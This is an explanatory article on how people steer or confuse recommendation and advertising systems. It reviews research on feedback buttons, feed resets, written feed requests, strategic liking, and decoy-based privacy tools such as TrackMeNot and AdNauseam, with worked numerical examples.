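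Lack of awareness limits use of the "Not interested" button more than reluctance does. Among people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to remove them. Only 38% had used the dislike button for that purpose.

The number of clicks required also affects how often people give feedback. On YouTube at the time, every kind of feedback took at least two clicks starting from a recommendation, and Mozilla's extension reduced that to one. Volunteers with the extra button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. A few very active people made these averages unreliable, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out anyone who had sent more than 50 pieces, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. People with the button did not watch fewer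 videos.

All of these volunteers had chosen to install a tool for reporting bad recommendations, so the general public would presumably send less feedback. But an easier button could lead ordinary users to send feedback more persistently, which is what made the sock puppets successful.

### Starting again with a reset

TikTok lets users refresh their main feed, called For You, and Instagram lets them reset their recommendations. YouTube users can get a similar result by deleting their entire watch and search history. A reset is attractive when a feed has gone wrong in several ways, because the user doesn't have to reject each topic separately, but it also erases what the system had correctly learned about their interests.

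None of the three audits tested TikTok's refresh or Instagram's reset. The closest test was the Michigan strategy of deleting watched videos. Each account had watched 40 videos and made 40 deletions, which must have nearly emptied its history. The topic's share of the homepage fell by 77% on average, and it fell to zero for the alt-right and the political left. Antitheist videos fell only from 32% to 24%, which was not a significant change. Liu and colleagues do not explain this exception.

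A reset also doesn't change the habits that shaped the old feed. In the TikTok experiments, new accounts searched for a topic and watched every video about it, and the topic took up about 40% of the next 200 videos. Most people's feeds would change more slowly than that. Still, someone who resets the feed and goes back to watching crash videos may have the old feed back within days.

Users therefore benefit from being selective about what they watch in the first few sessions after a reset. The system has little other data, so each video they finish will count for more than it would in a history of thousands.

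### Asking for a different feed in words

Since 2025, several platforms have let users adjust topics or describe what they want to see in ordinary language. Users can set these preferences in advance, whereas they can only select "Not interested" once an unwanted video has appeared.

| Platform | Control | Available since | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Topic sliders and Smart Keyword Filters | 2024 and 2025 | The sliders cover only broad topics that TikTok has chosen |
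| Instagram | "Your Algorithm" | December 2025, and across the app since June 2026 | English only |
| Threads | "Dear Algo" and "Your Algo" | February and June 2026 | Requests expire within days |
| X | Custom Timelines | April 2026 | Paying subscribers only |
| YouTube | "Your custom feed" | May 2026 | Launched in English in the US, with one feed at a time |
| Facebook | Written requests in "Your Algorithm" | October 2026 | Meta has given no measure of the effect |

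Instagram's tool shows users an AI-generated list of their inferred interests. They can remove topics, add new ones or type in what they want more or less of. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains in a later update that a change now affects the main feed, Reels and Explore together, and that some posts carry a label such as "From Running" to show which interest led to them. A user who has removed running can use the label to check whether that interest still affects what they see. However, the list is only a summary and may omit patterns that the ranking model has learned but that have no simple name.

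On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users could at first make requests only in public. They wrote a post that began with "Dear Algo" and said what they wanted, and their feed changed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Anyone could repost the request to apply it to their own feed. Asking in public may be fine when the subject is basketball, but it is less appealing for someone who wants to see fewer posts about dieting or miscarriage. In June, Threads began letting users make requests privately and choose whether they last one, three or seven days, Ammon News reported.

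YouTube instead lets viewers use a text prompt to create a second feed next to the normal one. A viewer might ask for guided meditations under ten minutes to unwind after work. The request expires after 30 days without use. But YouTube says that videos watched in the custom feed go into the ordinary watch history and may influence the main recommendations. The feature also requires watch history and search history to be on, according to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*, so people who have switched these off to get rid of recommendations can't use it.

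X has found it harder than it expected to let users control their feeds with written instructions. In 2025, Elon Musk promised that by December at the latest, users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, X's AI model (Social Media Today). In April 2026, paying subscribers got separate AI-built timelines (MacRumors, *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users*, 2026). Two months later, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the company had tried many versions of sliders and prompts, and he doubted whether people could express their preferences through toggles at all (Roboin, *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm*, 2026).

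Bier has a point, since few people could say what share of their feed should be science, and someone who asks for "less politics" may still want to know who won the election. Facebook is trying to get around this problem. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that when users press "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may now ask what they liked or disliked and let them answer in their own words. The answers could show whether a user who pressed one of the buttons on a crash video was reacting to crashes, the channel or cars.

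No outside researchers appear to have measured how much any of these written controls changes a feed. Facebook promises an immediate response, and Instagram says recommendations will adapt, but neither company has published figures. User reports can't replace such measurements. One early user of YouTube's custom feed complained of irrelevant results, while others in the same discussion welcomed the feature.

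Users can run a small test themselves by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to use a control. The one-day requests on Threads suit this test better than "Not interested" does, because they expire quickly.

### How a written request can change a ranking

The announcements from Meta and YouTube do not explain how their systems turn a user's written request into a ranking. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes one method and tests it on film recommendations.

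A platform could use a large language model to score how well each item fits a user's request, but with a billion videos, it would need a billion scores for every request. Scoring only the items already picked for the user's feed would take less work. If those are all crash videos, though, reordering them won't produce one about sharpening knives.

CTRL-Rec does the expensive work beforehand:

1. A language model writes many requests of the kind users might make, such as a wish for films with a certain mood or a ban on war films.
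2. Another language model scores how well particular films satisfy particular requests. The researchers collected 220,000 such scores.
3. They use the scores to train two smaller models, which turn requests and films into lists of numbers like those X uses to pick candidates. Training adjusts both models until the match between a request's list and a film's list gives roughly the score that the language model gave.
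4. The system calculates and stores the list for every film in advance.
5. When a user types a request, the system calculates one new list and compares it with all the stored ones.

The last step takes little computation even for a huge catalogue, and it can bring in items that the user's past behaviour would never have suggested.

The system then adds the result to the ordinary score:

Final score = engagement score + (control weight × predicted fit with the request)

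In the earlier example, the crash video scored 41 points and the knife video 30 without a penalty. Suppose the user asks for "practical videos, no accidents", and the predicted fit is 0.1 for the crash video and 0.9 for the knife video. With a control weight of 20, the knife video moves ahead, 48 points to 43. With a weight of 10, the crash video stays ahead, 42 to 39. As with "Not interested", the ranking depends on a weight that the platform would normally choose, although Carroll and colleagues note that the platform could let users set it.

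Under the formula, a relapse could also happen while a written request is still in force. If the user keeps watching crash videos and the expected watch time rises by ten seconds, the crash video gains ten points. At a control weight of 20, it would then lead again, 53 to 48.

(The researchers found that adding the raw scores worked less well than ranking the films separately by engagement and by fit and then combining the two ranks. They used the ranks in their experiments, but the principle is the same.)

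One simulation used pairs of users from a film-rating dataset to test whether one person's recommendations could be made to resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. Adding written requests reduced the remaining gap by about 30% for pairs with similar tastes and by up to about 45% for pairs with very different ones. However, a language model wrote the requests with access to the target list, and real users rarely know so precisely what they want.

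The researchers also had 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, use the filters alone for eight minutes and the filters plus written requests for another eight.

| Measure | Filters only | With written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
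| Share of films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Share of films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

All the differences were significant except those in effort and in films marked "Interested." People may rate a control highly because they enjoy having it, so the fall in films they had already seen is better evidence than their ratings that the recommendations changed. It is less clear that the recommendations became more appealing, because people marked about the same share "Interested."

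Films are also an easy case. The language models' training data probably covered most of them, while a social feed consists largely of videos posted that day. Letterboxd users tend to be enthusiasts who can describe what they like, and someone choosing a film is already thinking about what they want, which is seldom true of someone scrolling a feed.

CTRL-Rec scores each item separately, so it cannot handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as making half of it one type of content. A user who would be happy with two crash videos an evening, but not with 60, cannot ask for that. Carroll and colleagues leave such requests for future work.

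## Training a feed through watching, liking and skipping

Feed training means changing what one likes, skips and searches for, partly to influence future recommendations. Researchers call this strategization. It needs no special controls, because the system already learns from each of these actions.

### How people train their feeds

Some people use likes and watch time to steer what a feed recommends. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) quotes a listener who hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. In a survey of TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023), one person reported liking animal and comedy videos whenever the feed gets too dark. Another watches every video in the "correct" categories to the end, even those that don't interest them.

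Other people skip a guilty pleasure because they expect the system to recommend too much similar content, or they look at it somewhere the system can't link the viewing to them.

| Habit | What the user hopes for | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for effect | More of a topic or genre | The feed may bring more of the disliked kind |
| Skipping a guilty pleasure | No flood of similar items | The user misses something they enjoy |
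| Searching for a topic | A subject the feed has never shown | One search may be too weak a signal |
| Separate accounts for different moods | Tastes that don't mix | Each account has less to learn from |
| Private browsing | A look at something without a lasting record | Signing in connects the viewing to the account again |

People who hold back to protect their recommendations miss videos they would like to see. In a survey by Haupt and colleagues, about 30 of 100 American TikTok users said a private mode would change how they used the app. Some would watch things they found embarrassing. Others would explore new subjects, or watch videos they already enjoyed but did not want to "clog" their feed with.

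Roughly half of users seem to train their feeds. In the same survey, which Haupt and colleagues ran in the winter of 2022–23, nearly 60% said they did something to influence what TikTok showed them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found that 53% of 234 TikTok users steered future recommendations with likes or similar actions, and 90% believed TikTok used their past behaviour. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms; 92 thought their actions shaped their own feed, and 32 had acted deliberately to change other people's.

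The 47% figure from Cen and colleagues is uncertain. Their open-ended question included examples of feed training, which may have prompted people to agree. ChatGPT then sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as feed training had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. All four surveys also recruited people who answer questions online for money, and they may know more about algorithms than most users.

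### An experiment with a music player

People may say they train a feed when they don't, or train it without noticing. To observe the behaviour directly, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They analysed data from 657 of them, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme results.

Each person had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player picked songs at random, whatever the listener did, so better recommendations for one group could not explain a difference in behavior between groups.

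The researchers randomly varied the participants' incentive and the information they received before the second session. To vary the incentive, they had half of the participants read that the player would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half read that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and a third group received no new information.

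| Comparison | Difference in likes and dislikes per person |
|---|---|
| Told that likes count, against told nothing | 2.9 more |
| Told that listening time counts, against told nothing | 3.0 fewer |
| Promised recommendations, against not promised any | 3.6 more |

People who read that likes counted used the two buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who read that listening time counted. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 1.9. The second group seemed to vary their listening time more from song to song, as people might if they were using it to send a message, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

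Participants who expected recommendations also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They apparently gave up some enjoyment during the session to get through more songs and give more feedback.

People in experiments often do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect, and telling them that likes count comes close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues reply to this objection that the group told about listening time used fewer likes, although its instructions never mentioned them. That doesn't rule out a demand effect, because anyone told that one signal counts more may conclude that the researchers care less about the others.

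The incentive gives better evidence. Each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose and could not know what the other group had read. Neither version hinted at which buttons to press, yet the promise of recommendations changed all five behaviours the researchers measured, including clicks on pause and rewind, which no instruction had mentioned. Age groups also responded differently, which a common wish to please the researchers would not easily explain. The promise led to 5.6 extra fast skips among people under 35, compared with 1.3 among older people, who relied more on likes and dislikes.

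The experiment shows that people try to train a recommender. The songs were random, so liking one could not improve the next, and Cen and colleagues leave open whether training makes anyone's recommendations better.

### Acting on the wrong theory

Users seldom know how much each signal affects their feed, so they rely on guesses, which researchers call folk theories. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes how these theories guide many of the actions people take to shape their feeds. Actions based on a wrong theory can be useless. Kaplan and colleagues note that it is less clear which actions users should take on platforms that learn mostly from implicit signals.

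Suppose someone enjoys car crash videos but wants to see fewer of them, and believes the system learns only from likes. They watch each one to the end but avoid liking it. In the invented scoring example from earlier, withholding the like would lower the crash video's score by at most 1 point and leave the 40 points from watch time.

When Cen and colleagues promised participants recommendations, they pressed more buttons and skipped faster, but their listening times did not become more varied. The researchers infer that people expect algorithms to give more weight to likes than to listening time. That may be a reasonable expectation for music apps. On TikTok, watching may matter more than liking, though the audit by Mosnar and colleagues could not settle this.

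People also have theories about which subjects belong together. Haupt and colleagues asked respondents what they would watch to get more sports on TikTok, but offered no sports videos. Most chose beard-cutting over a song in a historic venue, and weight loss over dog training. More than half of the explanations relied on what men and women traditionally watch, and only about 10% on similarity in content.

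This theory is plausible, because a recommender that learns from other people's viewing may well connect beards with football if the same people watch both. But it may also respond by showing the user more beards. Watching football is a much clearer signal of interest in football.

Users seldom check their theories about how a feed responds to them, so wrong theories persist. One of Haupt and colleagues' respondents opens a video, closes it, opens it again and then searches for the topic. "I don't know if that actually works but it seems to," the respondent wrote. They could get a better idea by counting how many of 200 feed items are on that topic before and after doing this.

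### Why unusual tastes call for exaggeration

Even a user who knows exactly how the system works may have reason to misrepresent their taste. Haupt and colleagues show this with a signalling game, a model in which one side knows something and acts so that the other side will draw the right conclusion. The game has three stages:

1. The platform commits to a rule that turns early viewing into later recommendations.
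2. A new user, who knows the rule, sees a mix of content and decides what to watch.
3. The platform applies the rule and recommends one kind of content from then on.

In one model, a user gains 1 point for watching something enjoyable, loses 1 point for watching something unenjoyable, and gets 0 points for skipping. The platform is designed to make the user happy, but it naively assumes that people watch whatever they enjoy.

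This version of the researchers' main example has two types of user. Football fans enjoy every football video and 90% of cat videos, but no knife-sharpening videos. Knife fans enjoy 90% of knife-sharpening videos and 90% of cat videos, but no football videos. In the short early stage, users get an average of one chance to watch a video, though some get none and others get several. Each kind of video is equally likely to appear. Later recommendations count twice as much as a single early video. Some formulas in the printed example contain slips, so these figures come from working through the model.

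The platform uses the following rule:

| What the user watched early on | What the platform recommends later |
|---|---|
| At least one knife video | Knives |
| Football or cats, but no knives | Football |
| Nothing | Knives |

A knife fan who honestly watches whatever they enjoy has a 26% chance of watching at least one cat video and a 74% chance of watching no knife video. The chance of both is about 19%, and in that case the platform classifies them as a football fan. Correct recommendations would have been worth 1.8 points (2 × 0.9), so the knife fan loses about 0.35 points on average from this risk.

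They can remove the risk by skipping every cat video. This reduces their early enjoyment by 0.30 points but prevents a later loss of 0.35, for a net gain of 0.05. Football fans don't face this risk and can watch whatever they enjoy.

The rule makes sense only because knife fans all skip cat videos. Anyone who watches one must therefore be a football fan, and a user with an empty record is more likely to be a knife fan than a football fan as long as knife fans make up at least about 42% of users.

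If knife fans are a smaller minority, the platform does better to treat an empty record as a football fan's. Skipping cat videos then gains a knife fan nothing. The fan gains instead by exaggerating their interest in knives, watching every knife video, including the tenth of them that are dull, because any one could identify them to the platform. Watching the dull ones loses the fan 0.03 points on average but adds 0.04 points to the value of later recommendations.

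In both cases, people with minority tastes have to exaggerate them to fit a stereotype. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, this also harms others in the same group. When knife fans exaggerate, they appear in the platform's data to watch only knife videos, which makes an honest knife fan who watches a cat video harder to recognize. Each of them would do at least as well if they all stopped exaggerating, but no one gains by stopping alone.

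Knife fans gave up cat videos to get knife videos, but a feed of only cat videos would have pleased them just as often, 90% of the time. The same feed would have reduced football fans' enjoyment by only a tenth.

The model leaves out real platforms' interest in engagement, and it assumes that users know the rule and look far enough ahead to exploit it. Real users don't know the rule and may not look that far ahead. The model also has only one learning stage, whereas a real feed keeps learning, so a knife fan whom it misjudges one day can correct it the next. The pressure to exaggerate is probably greatest on a new account or after a reset, when each video makes up much of the record.

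Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms could ease this pressure by ignoring content that nearly everyone likes and telling users so. They also point out that explicit signals don't force the same trade-off, because a person can follow a knife channel without giving up cat content.

### Choosing what to like on a new account

*Solving the Cold Start Problem on One's Own as an End User* (Sato, 2025) presents an algorithm, PRETENDER, that could in principle help someone who moves from one service to another calculate what to like. Suppose a person has rated films on one service for years and joins a second that has no data about them. They can't simply copy their likes, because the second service may not have the same films, and they don't want to rate thousands of films again.

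PRETENDER takes the old likes and dislikes, a description of every item on both services (such as a film's genre and year) and the number of ratings the user is willing to give, K. It then looks for K likes and dislikes on the new service that together resemble the old record as closely as possible. One way to measure the difference is:

Distance² = average similarity within the new list + average similarity within the old list − 2 × average similarity between the lists

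The last term rewards items that resemble the old ones. The first term penalizes a new list full of near-duplicates, so twenty war films are a poor match for someone who liked one war film and nineteen other things.

The algorithm selects the items in four steps:

1. It lists every item on the new service twice, once as a possible like and once as a possible dislike.
2. It gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1/K, with all the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts them to make the distance as small as it can.
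3. No service accepts three-fifths of a like, so the algorithm selects each entry with a probability of K times its weight. With 20 ratings, an entry with a weight of 0.03 has a 60% chance of selection.
4. If this produces too many or too few entries, the algorithm removes or adds some until it has exactly K.

It can repeat the last two steps and keep the best list.

Sato proves that, with high probability, the result is not much worse than the best possible list of K ratings. The guaranteed limit on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of ratings halves the limit. The user doesn't need to know how the new service works. If the service's model fits the new ratings well and treats similar items similarly, it should also fit the old tastes, with an error that depends on the distance between the lists.

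Sato tested the method with 100 ratings per user on records of films, music and household goods. The table shows the average distance from the old record, where lower is better. The greedy method picks the items closest to any single old item. The last row allows fractional likes, so it is a limit that no real list can beat.

| Method | Films, some on both services | Films, none on both | Music | Household goods |
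|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.254 | 0.267 | 0.339 | 0.168 |
| Greedy choice | 0.298 | 0.340 | 0.356 | 0.304 |
| PRETENDER | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.077 |
| Theoretical limit | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.087 | 0.071 |

The greedy method did worse than choosing at random, probably because its picks were too alike. People who train a new account by liking twenty versions of their favourite thing may get poor results for the same reason.

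More ratings don't always help. For two users Sato examined closely, the match was best at roughly 32 to 64 ratings, then got worse as suitable films ran out.

One of those users had disliked *Cats Don't Dance*, an animated children's film that the second service lacked, so PRETENDER recommended disliking *Alice in Wonderland* and *Fantasia* instead. These dislikes roughly convey the user's taste, but they would be misleading if the user loved *Fantasia*.

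The results are promising, but they only measure how closely two lists match. Sato didn't test the lists on a working recommender. Many services also rely on patterns in who watches what, which outsiders can't see. Sato argues that descriptions are a reasonable substitute because similar films tend to attract similar audiences. The method would be even harder to use on a social feed, since its videos change daily and many have no useful description.

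The method also copies the person's old tastes, including any they regret. Someone who wants to stop seeing car crashes would first have to delete them from the old record.

### How fast a feed responds

Experiments on TikTok suggest that consistent behaviour can change a feed within a day or two of ordinary use. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding actions that steer a feed towards a chosen topic or mood. The researchers planned to train it by trial and error over thousands of videos, but TikTok's bot detection and limits on overuse made that impractical. Instead, the system liked every video that a language model classified as matching the target and skipped the rest.

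Each test began with a reset feed. The system went through at least 100 videos and continued until it had liked at least four of the last ten. It then scrolled through 50 more without liking anything. The researchers compared the results with those from an account that only scrolled.

| Target | Matching videos, compared with the account that only scrolled |
|---|---|
| Pets | About 3 times as many after 100 videos |
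| Sports | About twice as many after 100 videos |
| Anything sad | No clear difference |
| Sad videos about mental health | Twice as many after 125 videos, 3 times by the end |

The pet and sports feeds kept showing these topics at about the same rate during the 50 videos without likes, so the effect of the training lasted at least that long. But each row comes from a single run. The accounts also only liked or skipped videos, so the tests can't show whether a like changes the feed more than a long view does.

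Le and colleagues found that sadness affected the TikTok feed only when they combined it with a subject such as cats or mental health, and they suspect that TikTok personalizes by topic first. A user who wants a less depressing feed may therefore do better to identify the subjects that depress them and skip videos about them.

Searching for channels before watching their videos seems to help steer a feed. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) had accounts passively watch many partisan election videos, but this didn't give their feeds a clear political slant. They then had 20 accounts search for five partisan channels a day and watch ten videos from each. After three days, 17 of the 20 had feeds that leaned the intended way. Yan and Wu did not randomly assign accounts to the two methods, so searching may not explain the whole difference.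 The accounts also watched well-known channels instead of a random sample of videos.

Training can also affect the order of the comments under a video. Yan and Wu found that left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw nearly the same comments, but for about a quarter of the videos the order differed considerably.

Pecher and colleagues also began by searching for a topic and watching the results, then waited a day for TikTok to adjust to the new interests before measuring the feed. A user who searches for knife sharpening and sees no change an hour later might also do well to wait.

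*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research showing that TikTok often amplifies an interest within 200 recommendations, and that the median user watches about 90 videos a day. At that rate, 200 videos take a little over two days. A person who behaves less consistently than a sock puppet will probably need longer.

Much of a feed will stay the same despite training. In the TikTok audits by Kaplan and colleagues and by Mosnar and colleagues, fewer than half of the videos matched an account's interests. Users may still be able to influence the rest, since it may include related subjects that the researchers did not count. But a user who finds that half of a trained feed is about something else hasn't necessarily trained it badly.

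### Effort, lapses and shared accounts

Training a feed takes constant attention. A user who is shown 90 videos a day has to make 90 small decisions, often when they are tired and opened the app to avoid making decisions. Some methods also take extra time. The TikTok user who sits through dull videos because they are in the right category spends more of the evening on the feed, which is counterproductive for anyone who also wants to use it less.

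Lapses are hard to avoid because the videos people want to stop watching are usually the ones they find hard to skip. One respondent told Haupt and colleagues that TikTok kept showing certain videos because "I almost always get sucked into watching them." The respondent mostly used the videos as background noise and had seen many of them before. The system still records the viewing time, which can lead to a relapse.

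Other people can also undo the training. One participant in the study by Cen and colleagues worried about friends with different musical tastes searching for songs on the participant's phone. Another avoided linking accounts with other people, in case their preferences ended up "poisoning" the recommendations. On a family tablet, a child's cartoons and a parent's cooking videos go into the same history, and the system treats them as one person's taste.

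Separate accounts solve this problem if everyone remembers to switch, but they take some work to set up. Each TikTok account that Le and colleagues created needed its own phone number or email address, and TikTok enabled features such as liking and following only after two to four days of use. To make TikTok treat an account as new, the researchers refreshed its feed and reset three identifiers on the phone, two of them by editing system files. An ordinary user can't easily do that, so a second account on the same phone may not start entirely from scratch.

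Private browsing is easier for a single video, such as a link from a friend. One person told Cen and colleagues that they use it because it leaves them signed out.

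## Hiding real interests among decoy actions

Obfuscation adds misleading or ambiguous data to make a person's real interests harder to infer, whereas someone who trains a feed tries to give it better information about what they want. The added data comes from decoys, which are clicks, searches or page visits made only to distort a profile. People usually use software to generate decoys, because obfuscation can take far more of them than anyone would want to make by hand.

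### Why add data instead of withholding it

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum argue for this approach in their 2015 book *Obfuscation: A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest*. As Green summarizes their argument in *Data Noise as Protest*, adding misleading information is a legitimate way to resist when people can neither opt out of data collection nor see what companies do with the data.

The argument is stronger for some services than for others. Howe and Nissenbaum, in *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, point out that someone who dislikes being tracked by a search engine can switch to one that doesn't track. To avoid being tracked by advertisers, they might have to stop using the web.

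Blocking ads and trackers can't hide search queries, because a search engine has to receive a query to answer it. Blocking can also break websites. Degeling and Herrmann (2016) note in *Your Interests According to Google* that a tracker can recognize people who block it because they have no profile, whereas a false profile disguises them.

### How many decoys it takes

Suppose an ad system sorts clicks into 20 categories. A user makes 20 real clicks, 12 of them on camping. Software then adds decoy clicks spread evenly over all 20 categories. To see whether the interest in camping still shows, the system can compare the camping clicks with the number it would expect from someone with no preferences:

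z = (camping clicks − n/20) / √(n × 1/20 × 19/20)

Here n is the total number of clicks, real and decoy.

| Decoys | Total clicks | Camping clicks | Expected without a preference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 11.3 |
| 60 | 80 | 15 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 220 | 22 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 2,020 | 112 | 101 | 1.1 |

The decoys leave the 11 extra camping clicks in place but increase the random variation around them. With 200 decoys, the interest is still obvious, because chance would put a given category 3.4 or more standard deviations above its expected count only about once in 3,000 tries. With 2,000 decoys, the interest is hidden, because two or three of the 20 categories would look at least as popular as camping by chance. The camping excess falls below 2 standard deviations at about 620 decoys, or 31 for every real click.

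A hidden interest can become detectable again as clicks accumulate. If the user keeps clicking the same way for ten months, with 100 decoys per real click, the extra camping clicks grow tenfold but the random variation grows only about threefold. The z-score climbs back to about 3.6 unless the system discards old data.

The calculation also assumes that the system can't distinguish decoys from real clicks. If it can, it deletes all the decoys and is left with 12 camping clicks out of 20. Even partial detection makes the decoys much less effective. If the system detects and deletes 90% of the 2,000 decoys, 200 remain and z is 3.4 again.

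Choosing the decoys deliberately requires far fewer of them. The user in this example could bring every other category up to 12 clicks with 220 decoys, making the record perfectly flat. But the software would need to know the user's real interests and how the system sorts clicks, and a perfectly flat record would itself look suspicious.

### TrackMeNot's decoy searches

Howe and Nissenbaum released TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides real searches among fake ones, in 2006. It works as follows:

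1. The user installs it and chooses how often it should search. They can also restrict the topics, for example to avoid searches that would look bad at work.
2. The extension sends unrelated queries to the search engine in the background. zabouti.blot.im's *adnauseam baffle web trackers by obfuscating your movements online* (2015) gives "watch tokyo samsung" as an example.
3. The search engine receives the real and fake queries from the same browser and has to work out which are which.

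The third step has proved easier than the designers intended. *Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (Mac Aonghusa and Leith, 2017) describes earlier research in which ordinary machine-learning classifiers broke TrackMeNot's protection using only a short history of a user's searches. Another attack compared new queries with what was already known about the user. It identified 45.3% of TrackMeNot queries and 51.6% of those from GooPIR, a tool that adds misleading keywords to the real query instead of sending separate ones. Random queries stand out because a person's real searches tend to be about the same few things.

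Mac Aonghusa and Leith then tested whether random decoys would change what Google showed. Their scripts searched for eleven sensitive topics, such as divorce, diabetes and gambling, and repeated a fixed query at intervals. The researchers used the ads that appeared with the fixed query to estimate how clearly Google had detected the topic. For every topic, three to five revealing searches without decoys were enough for Google to infer that the user was probably interested in it.

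Adding one, two or three random decoys after every real search gave no consistent protection. For searches about being gay, the ads became more revealing at all three levels. This is roughly what we would expect from the camping example, where three decoys per real click only lowered z from 11.3 to 5.6.

The researchers had more success with a proxy topic, a harmless subject that attracts many ads. They hid the sensitive searches among searches for concert tickets, bargain holidays or a new car, and this protected all the sensitive topics they tested. A steady stream of car searches gives the search engine a plausible and profitable interest to act on instead, which random decoys don't.

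The test covers only what the ads revealed. Google could have recorded an interest in divorce and still shown car ads because they paid better. A proxy topic may therefore be enough for someone who doesn't want ads for divorce lawyers on a shared computer, but it is less reassuring for someone worried about what Google stores.

### AdNauseam's decoy clicks

AdNauseam applies the same idea to ads. Howe, Nissenbaum and the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv created it in 2014. Howe and Nissenbaum describe how the browser extension handles each page:

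1. It compares the page's requests with public lists of ads and trackers, using code from the ad blocker uBlock Origin, and blocks the invisible trackers.
2. It lets visible ads download but, if the user has chosen this option, hides them.
3. It saves a copy of each ad in a "vault", where the user can see what advertisers have been showing them.
4. It clicks some or all of the ads in the background. The user sets the chance that it will click each one, from 0 to 100%.

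By default, it leaves alone the ads on sites that have made a formal commitment not to track visitors.

Howe and Nissenbaum give two reasons for AdNauseam to click ads as well as hide them. First, an ad blocker protects only the person who installs it, while false clicks could make the data less valuable and so discourage tracking in general. Second, clicking lets users protest surveillance, whereas the industry tends to interpret ad blocking as a complaint about ugly or annoying ads.

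These aims conflict, as Howe and Nissenbaum acknowledge, because a protest works best if the company notices it, while decoys work best if it doesn't. If the extension clicks every ad, the ad network can easily spot the user and discard all of that user's clicks. The user then gets about the same protection as from a blocker, without polluting anyone's data. A low setting is harder to detect but produces fewer decoys, and a few decoys hide little, as the camping example shows.

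Some ad networks don't register AdNauseam's decoy clicks. The tool sends the request that a click would normally send, but to protect users from malicious code, it doesn't run anything that comes back. These networks respond to a click with code that has to run before the click counts.

In January 2021, *MIT Technology Review* published a test of whether Google counts AdNauseam's clicks. Lee McGuigan, a media researcher at the University of North Carolina, ran it with Nissenbaum, using accounts on Google's systems for buying and hosting ads. One automated browser clicked more than 900 Google ads in seven days, according to Green. Google charged the advertiser's account for clicks, credited the website's account and eventually sent the researchers a cheque for $100. InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google’s Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy* quotes McGuigan's conclusion that AdNauseam works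 "most of the time".

Google replied that it filters out "the vast majority of this automated fake activity" and that such a small experiment did not represent its detection methods. The cheque is still good evidence that Google charged for some of the clicks, but it doesn't show whether they affected the user's profile. Google could charge for a click without changing the profile, or ignore a click when billing but still use it in the profile.

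The 2021 test doesn't support the claim in *The ad blocker that fights back* (2025) that AdNauseam makes a user's advertising profile "useless". The extension's developers, Howe and Nissenbaum, are more cautious. They write that a proper evaluation would need evidence that the clicks both register and affect the resulting profile, and they leave this to future work.

### Whether clicking one's own ads hides anything

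Another problem with AdNauseam is that it clicks on ads the ad system has already chosen for the user, so its decoy clicks are not spread evenly across interests. If the system has correctly inferred that someone likes camping, it will show them a lot of camping ads, and the extension will click on those too.

Suppose 30% of the ads are for camping. After 200 automatic clicks, the user in the earlier example has 72 camping clicks out of 220, and z is 19 instead of 3.4. After 2,000 automatic clicks, z is 52. If the system only counts clicks, more decoys make the user's interest in camping more obvious.

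A system that compares clicks with the number of ads shown can't learn a user's interests from clicks if AdNauseam clicks every ad. Say the user used to click 4% of camping ads and 1% of all others. With AdNauseam set to click everything, both rates become 100%. The system can still use what it knew before.

Both kinds of calculation are common in advertising. A tent maker that wants to reach everyone who clicked its last ad only needs a list of those people, and AdNauseam puts the user on it. A model that predicts clicks usually also uses data on how often the user ignored similar ads. The extension may therefore add false interests to one part of an ad system while confirming the user's profile in another.

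With AdNauseam's default settings, users may also have no real ad clicks to hide. Howe and Nissenbaum point out that people who hide all ads from sites that track them can't click on those ads. Trackers would then learn about these people mostly from the pages they visit, which decoy ad clicks do not conceal.

### What decoys did to Google's interest profiles

Degeling and Herrmann measured the effect on an actual profile. At the time, Google let people see the interests it had assigned to their browser, even if they had no account. The researchers collected links that 506 Reddit users had posted, about 96 per user, and had an automated browser visit each user's links as if it were that person. Google assigned each browser an average of 16 interests, which fell into about 8 of 24 broad categories, such as sports or finance.

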